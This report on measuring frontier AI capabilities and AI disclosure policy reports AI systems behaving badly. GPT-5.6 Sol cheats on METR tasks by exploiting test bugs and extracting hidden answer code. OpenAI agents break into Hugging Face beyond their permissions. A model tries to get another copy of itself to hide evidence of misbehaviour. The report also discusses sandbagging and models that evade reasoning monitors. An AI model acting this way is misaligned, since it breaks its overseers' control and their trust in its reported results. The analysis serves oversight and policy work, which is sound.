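In June 2026, METR (2026) published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ only in how METR counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

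| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest values equals about 18 months of progress. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

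The right way to count cheating depends on what the analyst wants to know. A model that steals the answer to a research problem hasn't shown that it can do research, so the lowest result under the different counting rules is the safest guide to research ability. For cyber operations, finding a flaw in the test environment is itself a sign of skill. A report that describes the cheating and gives the result under each rule would help analysts assess both abilities.

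METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The same METR update found clear weaknesses in judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

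### Computing budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how models' results change with their token budget. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A full attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. With 100 million tokens, the models completed about 22 steps on average, and their results were still improving as the budget grew. A tester with a much smaller token budget might have reported that neither model could complete the attack.

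Epoch AI similarly distinguishes between results under a fixed budget and results with unlimited attempts for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Erdős. Fixed-budget results are a better guide to what a user can expect for a given sum, while results with unlimited attempts are closer to what a determined state could get. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, a user who pays for 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one solution. Repeated attempts are valuable when wrong answers are easy to recognise, as with a proof that a computer can check, but much less so when each answer has to be tested at sea.

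A larger budget may also improve results very little. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had already worked on for almost two years. People had needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each further 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

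The cost of the human work in this experiment is very uncertain, since it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. But the design is well suited to testing whether a country with ten times as much AI computing power makes discoveries decisively faster, which is one of the questions Pruet and colleagues ask. If results stop improving after a few thousand dollars, the extra computing power won't make discoveries decisively faster.

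### A simulated network and a real one

In December 2026, UK AISI published results for Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no attack route planted by its designers. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts and that an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth.

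The attacks were cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Succeeding in 12 out of 12 attempts doesn't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 74% would have about a 3% chance of the same record.

It is harder to say how well the result predicts a real attack, because the test was easier than attacking a real network in some ways and harder in others.

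| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the estimate of real danger |
|---|---|
| No security team watched or responded | Too high |
| A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start | Too high |
| The testers had turned off some built-in protections | Too high |
| No person guided the models | Too low |
| The network had no real users or outdated systems | Probably too low |
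| The network had no cloud services | Unclear |

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Both points seem right, which makes the result more alarming for a small hospital than for a defence ministry that monitors its network all night.

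UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so its results apply to a state that owns a model or has stolen its weights. An analyst studying criminals with ordinary accounts would also need results with the safeguards on. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much protection the safeguards provide, and therefore how much a thief who could remove them would gain.

A test with a single final goal can make steady improvement look abrupt. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the attacker must complete all of them in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the whole attack in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it completes 12%, and at 99% it completes 82%. The change from no successes to 12 out of 12 could therefore reflect steady improvement rather than the abrupt kind that gives a trailing state a reason to strike early. Reports should say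 how far each attempt got, as UK AISI does for The Last Ones, so that analysts can see a model getting close before it first succeeds.

### Tests and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger humanity. He draws partly on weaknesses that METR itself published: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves working with or against other agents, few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. All four weaknesses are serious for military work, where an opponent reacts, fuel runs out and a mistake can sink a ship.

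Witkin's conclusion goes too far, though, because a flawed test can still show that one model is better than another, even if it is a much weaker guide to what either can do in practice. A later report in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* series estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By this measure, the 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI was a few hours, while newer METR tests put comparable models at about a week. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

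Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says the gap between tests and real work is widening. His evidence is that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart. OpenAI's overall success rates support his claim less clearly. Agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At these lower success rates, the length of task they could manage therefore at least doubled in seven months, which is consistent with a four-month doubling time (a 3.4-fold increase over the same period).

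Developers could help analysts interpret test results by reporting them alongside measures of real work for the same model and period. If a 10% rise in a test score has usually come with a 3% rise in completed work, an analyst can discount the next test result accordingly.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is a rare randomised comparison of people working with and without AI. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The main outcome was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

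This null result does not rule out a large effect, because so few people finished. Reliably detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would have taken more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

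UK AISI's own studies were more alarming. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult procedure as those with only internet access. The institute also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding doesn't contradict the trial, because writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out without practice. The second is harder to compare with the trial unless we know how many novices would have succeeded without AI.

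The trial used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times, so it does not show that the models of late 2026 are equally unhelpful to novices. It is worth repeating with each major generation of models, with more participants and some tasks easy enough that many of them will finish. For relations between states, it matters more how much AI helps a well-equipped laboratory full of experts, which a trial with novices can't measure.

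### Measuring the effect on military science

Most current evidence about how much AI speeds up skilled work comes from self-reports. The median respondent in a METR survey of 349 technical workers thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that effect. The figure may not hold for people who grow crystals or test underwater sensors, even if it is right for programmers. Pruet and colleagues report that long-range forecasts by NATO's Science and Technology Organization recognise that AI could disrupt their timescales, but that nobody can yet quantify the disruption.

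AI results in mathematics don't carry over directly to fields that depend on physical hardware. *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, reported in November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If the proof holds up, it is a major achievement. But a mathematician can check a proof with a computer, whereas a new sensor for detecting submarines has to be built and has to survive salt water. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore stronger evidence that AI could help break codes than that it could help find submarines.

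A good study would randomly assign real projects of military relevance, such as finding a material that meets a stated sensitivity, to teams with and without the newest models. It would measure the time until a physical test confirms the result. Counting papers would be misleading, because AI can help people write more papers without helping them discover more.

Such a study would not need to be very large to answer the strategic question. Suppose comparable projects typically vary in length by a factor of about 1.65 either way. A study would then need about nine projects in each group to reliably detect that AI halves the time, and about 350 in each group to detect a 10% saving. A tenfold acceleration of the kind that worries naval planners would be obvious from a handful of projects.

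One practical problem is that researchers may refuse to work without AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. The study could avoid this problem by giving every team a model and randomly varying the inference budget, for example $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 per project. Varying the budget would also show directly what a country gains from having more chips.

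The other problem is time, because a model tested in a three-year project would be obsolete before the results came in. Researchers could instead measure separate stages, such as choosing candidate materials, making samples and testing them, and repeat the measurements whenever a much better model appears. If choosing candidates took a fifth of a project's time, making that stage almost instant would speed up the project at most 1.25 times, by Amdahl's law. A developer could supply models before release, without the safeguards that might block answers to military questions, and record the computing power used. The laboratory would have to supply the problems, and a government would probably want to keep some results secret.

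### Whether AI can infer secrets

Pruet and colleagues distinguish two kinds of secret. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world, such as an algorithm or a weapons physics technique, that a skilled enough outsider could discover independently. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, and a model might infer them from patterns in public behaviour. Anne Neuberger, whom they interviewed, worried that enemies could find American forces this way because the forces operate in habitual ways.

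A developer could test whether a model can reconstruct secrets by using ones that have since become public. Today's models have probably read about those secrets, so the test would need a model trained only on text written before the secret came out. For older secrets, there may be too little text to train a good model. Alternatively, cleared staff could test a model on current secrets, using a sealed network. They could draw their questions from official classification guides, which list what must stay secret. The US Department of Energy alone had 128 such guides in fiscal year 2022.

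The score should include wrong answers. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 solutions to a secret design problem and one is right. If each takes $10,000 to check, finding the right one costs at most $10 million. If each check needs a $100 million experiment, the list is almost useless. There may be no way to check a guess about a social secret, such as a rival's war plans, and a confident wrong guess could be more dangerous than ignorance. Testers should therefore compare the model with human intelligence analysts who have the same public documents, and record how often each is confident and wrong.

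The trend matters more than today's result because much information must stay secret for decades. Suppose inferring a secret now takes $1 billion of computing. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of nine each year, the slowest rate that Epoch AI found, the same inference will cost about $1.4 million in three years.

Responding to a new way of exposing secrets can take decades, as it has with encryption. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used codes, but the American standards institute NIST didn't announce a competition for replacement codes until 2016. Adversaries can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a capable quantum computer. Similarly, if a country learns in 2030 that AI models can infer its secrets from public information, it can't take back what it published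 in 2026.

Rivals could learn where to look from a detailed report of such a test. A developer and a government could instead publish only a general trend and share results for each type of secret with cleared analysts.

### Scope, monitoring and theft

A very capable model can still do things its owner did not authorise, as when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A developer should report how often its agents exceed their permissions, how serious the cases were, and how many tasks the agents did in total. Even at a rate of one in 10,000 tasks, a company whose agents do 400,000 tasks a day would have 40 such cases daily.

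Analysts also need to know whether people can detect when a model underperforms on purpose. Current reasoning models write out much of their working in words, which a monitor can read. METR used an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Without such a check, a low score could mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it is hiding it.

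The check works only while the model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training the model against its written reasoning, since that training could teach it to conceal its intentions. OpenAI also shared cases from internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such cases, but added that a future model with far fewer of them might be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. Analysts therefore need results from the planted-sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose, as well as a count of real cases.

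The protection of model weights determines who else could obtain these capabilities. Published company policies are a poor source of information about that protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk treatment, which includes preventing theft of the weights, was 21%. The scores cover written commitments, so actual security could be better or worse. A developer could say what class of attacker its defences are meant to stop, whether an outside team has tried to defeat them, and how far that team got, without revealing how the defences work.

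METR has tried to turn needs like these into specific requests. Its *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* describes areas where developers could be more open and technical questions they could answer. METR applied this approach to GPT-5, for which OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities and its results from monitoring the model's reasoning were not misleading.

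The most useful things for a security analyst to know are whether the model saw the test tasks during training, whether the developer's own staff get better results than outside testers and with what tools, and whether the developer has a stronger version that it didn't submit. Any of these could change the meaning of every reported score, and outsiders would have great difficulty finding them out for themselves. Even testers who get this information may be unable to pass it on. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

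## What disclosure can cost and how to lower the cost

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers. A disclosure could also help a thief, support a lawsuit, prompt new rules, break competition law or move a share price. Preparing the disclosure should cost little by comparison. Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that developers already know when and where they will train a model and how much computing power they will use. Writing this down costs a small fraction of what the training does.

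### What developers stand to lose

Competitors could use a disclosure to save money on research. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A rival that could skip a tenth of the same work would save about $450 million. Nobody has measured such a saving, though, and the published arguments mostly list what companies might object to disclosing. Belfield expects companies to guard training dates, because a rival could time its own release to come first, and training compute, because it reveals costs. Anthropic's redactions show that one company takes the danger seriously, but they don't show that a rival has ever gained from a disclosure.

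Thieves and foreign intelligence services gain most from details of where a model is kept and how its owner guards it. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by Gladstone AI, a firm that had unusual access to the laboratories. The report describes attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware draws. This is second-hand evidence that security is weak. It doesn't show that published information helped anyone break in, and the power technique would work against a company that disclosed nothing.

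Belfield accepts that naming the site of a training run could invite a cyberattack, but he doubts that the site can stay secret, since a one-gigawatt cluster would make economic sense only for training. That economic claim looks less certain now that OpenAI uses about half of its compute to serve customers. A satellite photograph can show a large site but not whether a valuable new model is training there this month, so a developer has good reason not to disclose the date and place of a training run together.

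Disclosures can also create legal liability. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) warns that reporting safety information could expose a developer to lawsuits, and that a duty to disclose test results might discourage thorough testing. Belfield mentions the allegation that descriptions of training data could reveal copyrighted material and so help people sue. These predictions are plausible, but they apply to some facts far more than others. For example, a log showing that managers ignored repeated warnings might prove negligence, which a chip count is unlikely to do.

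New regulation differs from the other drawbacks of disclosure because it may benefit everyone except the developer. Under a rule like ARI's, which starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be tempted to report 9 × 10²⁵, and outsiders whose estimates are off by a factor of three couldn't catch it. But if accurate figures reveal a real danger, the resulting rules are a reason to want those figures disclosed. Disclosure could also lead to a bad rule written in a hurry, but so could silence. Belfield argues that governments are more likely to overreact if they learn of a powerful model only from a company's blog post.

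Exchanging information with competitors can raise antitrust concerns. If two developers tell each other that neither will have spare chips before next autumn, each knows it can raise prices without losing customers to the other. Belfield is nearly right that sharing with the public or with governments should raise no such concern, but public statements can still lead to enforcement. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valissis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a public call with investors to invite its rival to end a price war. Sharing test results carries little of this risk compared with sharing capacity plans or prices.

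Investors become a larger concern as developers seek stock-market listings. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a nonprofit coalition, gives the usual test in reporting standards, which is that information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. Companies must disclose material information, so a listed developer may be unable to hold back an important figure for six months. Being listed also gives a developer a new reason to choose flattering measures. If developers report confidentially, an official who learns early that a new model has failed could profit by selling shares. The draft covers what to tell investors but not how they react, and the harms involving investors have the least evidence of those discussed here.

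### When a disclosure helps an attacker

Disclosure can sometimes harm the public. Suppose a developer finds that its model can take over a certain type of water-pump controller, and the manufacturer needs 60 days to fix the flaw. If the developer publishes at once, attackers have 60 days to use the information. The developer can reduce this risk by telling the manufacturer first and the public after the fix, when the information is much less useful to attackers.

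Delaying disclosure is much less useful in biology, where there may be no fix to wait for. Kolt and colleagues recognise that criminals could intercept dangerous information or that its intended recipients could misuse it, but they would still send the results of biological tests to other developers and independent experts as well as to governments. It seems reasonable to share scores that widely, but not the questions and answers that produced them.

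### Openness and secrecy

IFP argues that publishing industry-level metrics is unlikely to change the balance between companies or countries, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know them already. It adds that the industry's secrecy is recent. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it.

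IFP asserts but doesn't show that the leading companies know these things. Even if they do, a company far behind them or a state starting a new programme may not. The 2020 precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the models of 2026 can break into a defended network, which GPT-3 could not do.

Arnold argues for secrecy, although he has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. He compares laboratories working towards AGI to private nuclear facilities and argues that disclosure rules can't protect them from spies. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information, and the state would enforce secrecy for weights, novel algorithms and architectures. For high-risk models, he wants security clearances, government-audited data centres, and a classification system that treats the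 models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

Arnold gives good evidence that spies want these secrets, including an indictment over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google and a former FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. But this evidence supports securing weights and code much more than it supports withholding a yearly percentage. Classifying the methods would also worsen the poor visibility between rival states that Arnold himself described in AI Frontiers.

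Security conflicts mainly with publishing information, and developers can strengthen it without telling the government less. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), outlines a strict regime with inspections and government attempts to break in, under which developers would also have to report incidents and submit quarterly risk reports.

### A disputed number

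The share of training compute that goes to post-training is a good test of both arguments. IFP would have the industry publish the theoretically best share, as general science, and each company publish its actual share. Arnold doesn't discuss this share. His intermediate tier would probably allow its release, because it isn't a weight, an algorithm or an architecture. His top tier would probably forbid it, because it reveals something about how the developer built the model.

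In autumn 2024, just as reasoning techniques were making post-training more worthwhile, OpenAI's post-training share could have been valuable to competitors. A rival that saw it rise from 1% to 10% would have learned that post-training was worth investigating, but not which methods to use. By late 2026, every leading company knows that reinforcement learning is worthwhile and would learn much less from the same figure.

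IFP's argument therefore holds only for established methods. Its exception for breakthroughs only partly solves this problem, because a developer that suddenly stops publishing a figure hints that it has made a breakthrough. Having every company publish after the same fixed delay would avoid that signal.

Publishing the split between pre-training and post-training compute could also help a state with few chips. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and 10²⁵ of post-training, and a comparable pre-trained model is available with open weights. A state that knows the post-training methods can start from the open model and skip pre-training. With the same type of chip and 100-day run as in the earlier examples, it would need about 3,300 chips instead of about 36,000. That state could learn from the published split that the capability is within reach, which is also what a security analyst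 would use the split to find out.

Secrecy is therefore justified for the current, exact figure but not for an old or rough one. If open-weight models keep catching up within a year, publishing the figure a year late would do a developer little harm. The developer could give the government the current figure in confidence.

### Ways to share less than everything

Aggregation, which combines several companies' figures into a total or an average, hides less when few companies take part. If five developers report an average post-training share of 30%, one whose own share is 10% can work out that the other four average 35%. Aggregation may also hide more from analysts than from competitors. If one company's share jumps from 10% to 60% while the other four stay at 10%, the average rises only to 20%, and outside analysts cannot tell whether one company's share rose sharply or all five rose slightly.

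Limits on use let a recipient use information only for some purposes. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill that would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum can also write limits on use into agreements between members. But if a limit were so strict that officials could not act on a serious danger they learned about, the report would be of very little use to them.

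Developers can share different amounts of detail with different audiences. Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive information about development and deployment, such as architecture and compute. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but developers would have to contribute their own to receive it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information are sometimes hard to separate, because a new technique for controlling a model can also make it more capable.

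The same paper suggests removing companies' names from damaging reports, although readers may recognise a company from the tests it ran. Companies may also hesitate to report before their competitors do, so each could pay a bond when it joins and get the money back in instalments as it keeps reporting in good faith. The paper dates from April 2024 and proposes these measures without testing them.

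Each additional recipient is another place where information can leak. Mitch and colleagues also warn that a security team with more information than it can process may miss what matters.

### One fact in four forms

Ranges, indices and delay each hide something different. Suppose a developer's post-training share was 12% in December 2025, 24% in June 2026 and 42% in December 2026. These are the forms in which it could report the share in December 2026:

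| Form | What the developer reports | What the analyst loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 42% | Nothing about the share, though the total compute is still unknown |
| Range | 25% to 50% | Any change inside the range, even a near doubling from 26% to 50% |
| Index | 350, with December 2025 set at 100 | The level, since the share could have risen from 2% to 7% |
| Six months late | 24%, the figure for June | The latest rise, from 24% to 42% |

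The best form depends on the question. An analyst watching for sudden change would prefer the index. An analyst who wants to know how much longer post-training can keep growing faster than total compute needs the share itself, because a 42% share can grow at most 2.4-fold, while a 7% share can grow 14-fold. Even the wide range is better than the index for that purpose.

Two releases that seem harmless separately can together reveal the secret. Suppose the developer publishes the index on time and the exact figure six months late. In December, readers know that the index is 350, that it was 200 in June, and that June's true share was 24%. They can then calculate the current share as 24% × 350 ÷ 200, or 42%. A developer should therefore choose one public form for each fact and keep to it.

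### What US law protects

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the information ends this protection, but reporting it confidentially to the government doesn't necessarily do so. A separate criminal statute punishes federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority. Trade-secret law allows independent discovery, however, so it doesn't stop a competitor from working out a figure from a published range or index.

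Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the law's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer would be wise to get that promise in writing before it reports.

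When companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 exempts that information from FOIA and restricts its use in civil lawsuits. A report on how well a data centre resists attack might qualify for this protection, but a figure for the share of research led by AI almost certainly wouldn't.

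The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects a narrow class of information more fully. A company that shares such information with the government keeps its trade-secret rights, and agencies must withhold the information from the public. Agencies can't use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, although they may use it to inform rules on preventing cyber threats. Competitors can exchange it for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The Act doesn't give agencies any power to demand information.

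These protections apply only to "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The U.S. Code (2017) defines the indicators to include security vulnerabilities and the harm done by an incident. A developer could use the Act to report the flaw in the pump controller, but not its own chip count or compute split, because neither describes a cyber threat. Agencies may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as countering cyber threats or a specific threat of death, and the list does not include judging the balance of power between states.

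The Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to state that the Act protects AI laboratories and covers AI-specific vulnerabilities. Even then, most facts about compute and research automation would remain unprotected.

The Act is also due to expire soon, on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during the autumn 2025 government shutdown and again in early 2026. Senator Rand Paul has held up a long-term renewal over free-speech concerns. The House's annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but Legal 500's *The 2026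 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called that bill's future uncertain in mid-November.

The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that negotiators in early December were discussing a stopgap spending law to last until late March. That law could extend the Act, as September's stopgap did. A developer can't safely base a permanent reporting system on a law that Congress renews a few months at a time.

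Antitrust guidance has become less helpful too. Companies in many industries used to follow a "safety zone" that the Justice Department and the FTC wrote for health care. A third party had to collect the figures, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, and none could supply more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The old conditions are still a sensible starting point, but a company would need legal advice on what applies now. A total of the five leading developers' chips would not have met the 25% limit, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI holds 28% of those chips and Google DeepMind 26%.

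If a law forces developers to publish information, they may challenge it in court. American courts readily let governments require purely factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, but they are stricter about statements on contested subjects. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish a training date therefore seems more likely to survive a challenge than a requirement to publish an opinion on catastrophic risk.

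Forcing a company to publish a trade secret can also amount to taking private property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Confidential reports to a government are easier to defend on both grounds.

### Matching facts to audiences

The table is this report's own synthesis, and its delays are judgements. The default is publication, with restrictions only where a specific harm seems likely. "Government" means staff with security clearances in the developer's own government, who would receive each fact without delay. A listed company would have to publish a fact sooner if the law requires it to tell investors.

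| Fact | What the government receives | What the public receives | Public delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability | Exact ratio, by source of the gain | Rounded ratio, without the methods | Three months |
| Tasks completed per chip per day at a stated quality | Exact figure for each model | Range | Six months |
| Split of compute between research and customers | Exact quarterly figures | Range | Six months |
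| Split of compute between pre-training and post-training | Exact quarterly figures | Range | One year |
| Planned computing capacity | Exact figures by chip type and date | Range, for sites with public permits | None |
| Time needed to redirect chips in a crisis | Exact figures for a day, a week and a month | Nothing | Not published |
| Compute used to train a model | Exact figure and what it covers | Rounded figure and what it covers | Until the model's release |
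| Start of internal use | Exact date | Exact date | Until the model's release |
| Share of AI research led by AI | Exact share of human hours, with an outside check | Share rounded to the nearest five points | Three months |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Each important change, within four business days | Industry-wide summary | Up to one year |
| General test results at several computing budgets | Exact results | Exact results | Until the model's release |
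| Hacking and biology results with safeguards off | Exact results and methods | Broad level of ability | Until defenders have had time to prepare |
| Software flaws that a model finds | Full details, also sent to the software's maker | Full details | Until a fix is available |
| Ability to infer state secrets | Results for each type of secret | General trend | One year |
| Protection of model weights | Full results of attempted break-ins | Class of attacker that the defences should stop | None |

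## What laws and government agreements already supply

Existing laws and agreements supply only a few of these facts. They were written mainly to prevent accidents and misuse, so they barely cover the computing power and research automation that affect the balance of power between countries. Three US states and the European Union now regulate frontier developers, while the US and British governments test models under voluntary agreements.

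### Three state laws

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also uses these thresholds.

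| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
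| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state accepts |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
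| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions, and summaries of the developer's risk assessments. Developers can include all this in their system cards, where much of it already appears. Security analysts gain more from a rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It makes published claims somewhat more trustworthy, although California's maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

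Training compute determines which models the laws cover, but none of the three laws requires developers to publish how much they used. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large frontier developers. A listing shows only that a company has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 33,000 chips running for 100 days under the earlier assumptions about chips. The lists will not distinguish a company that used that many chips from one that used ten times as many.

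The public reports also come too late to correct the error in release dates. The laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer could use a model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report on it. During that year, the state would receive confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are the closest the three laws come to covering research automation, but they don't have to include the date internal use began, the number of agents, or the share of research that AI does.

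The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summaries further. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must escape control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction. All three laws exclude the lawful activity of the federal government. An AI system that let the US Navy find every Russian missile submarine could therefore upset strategic stability without being a catastrophic risk under these laws.

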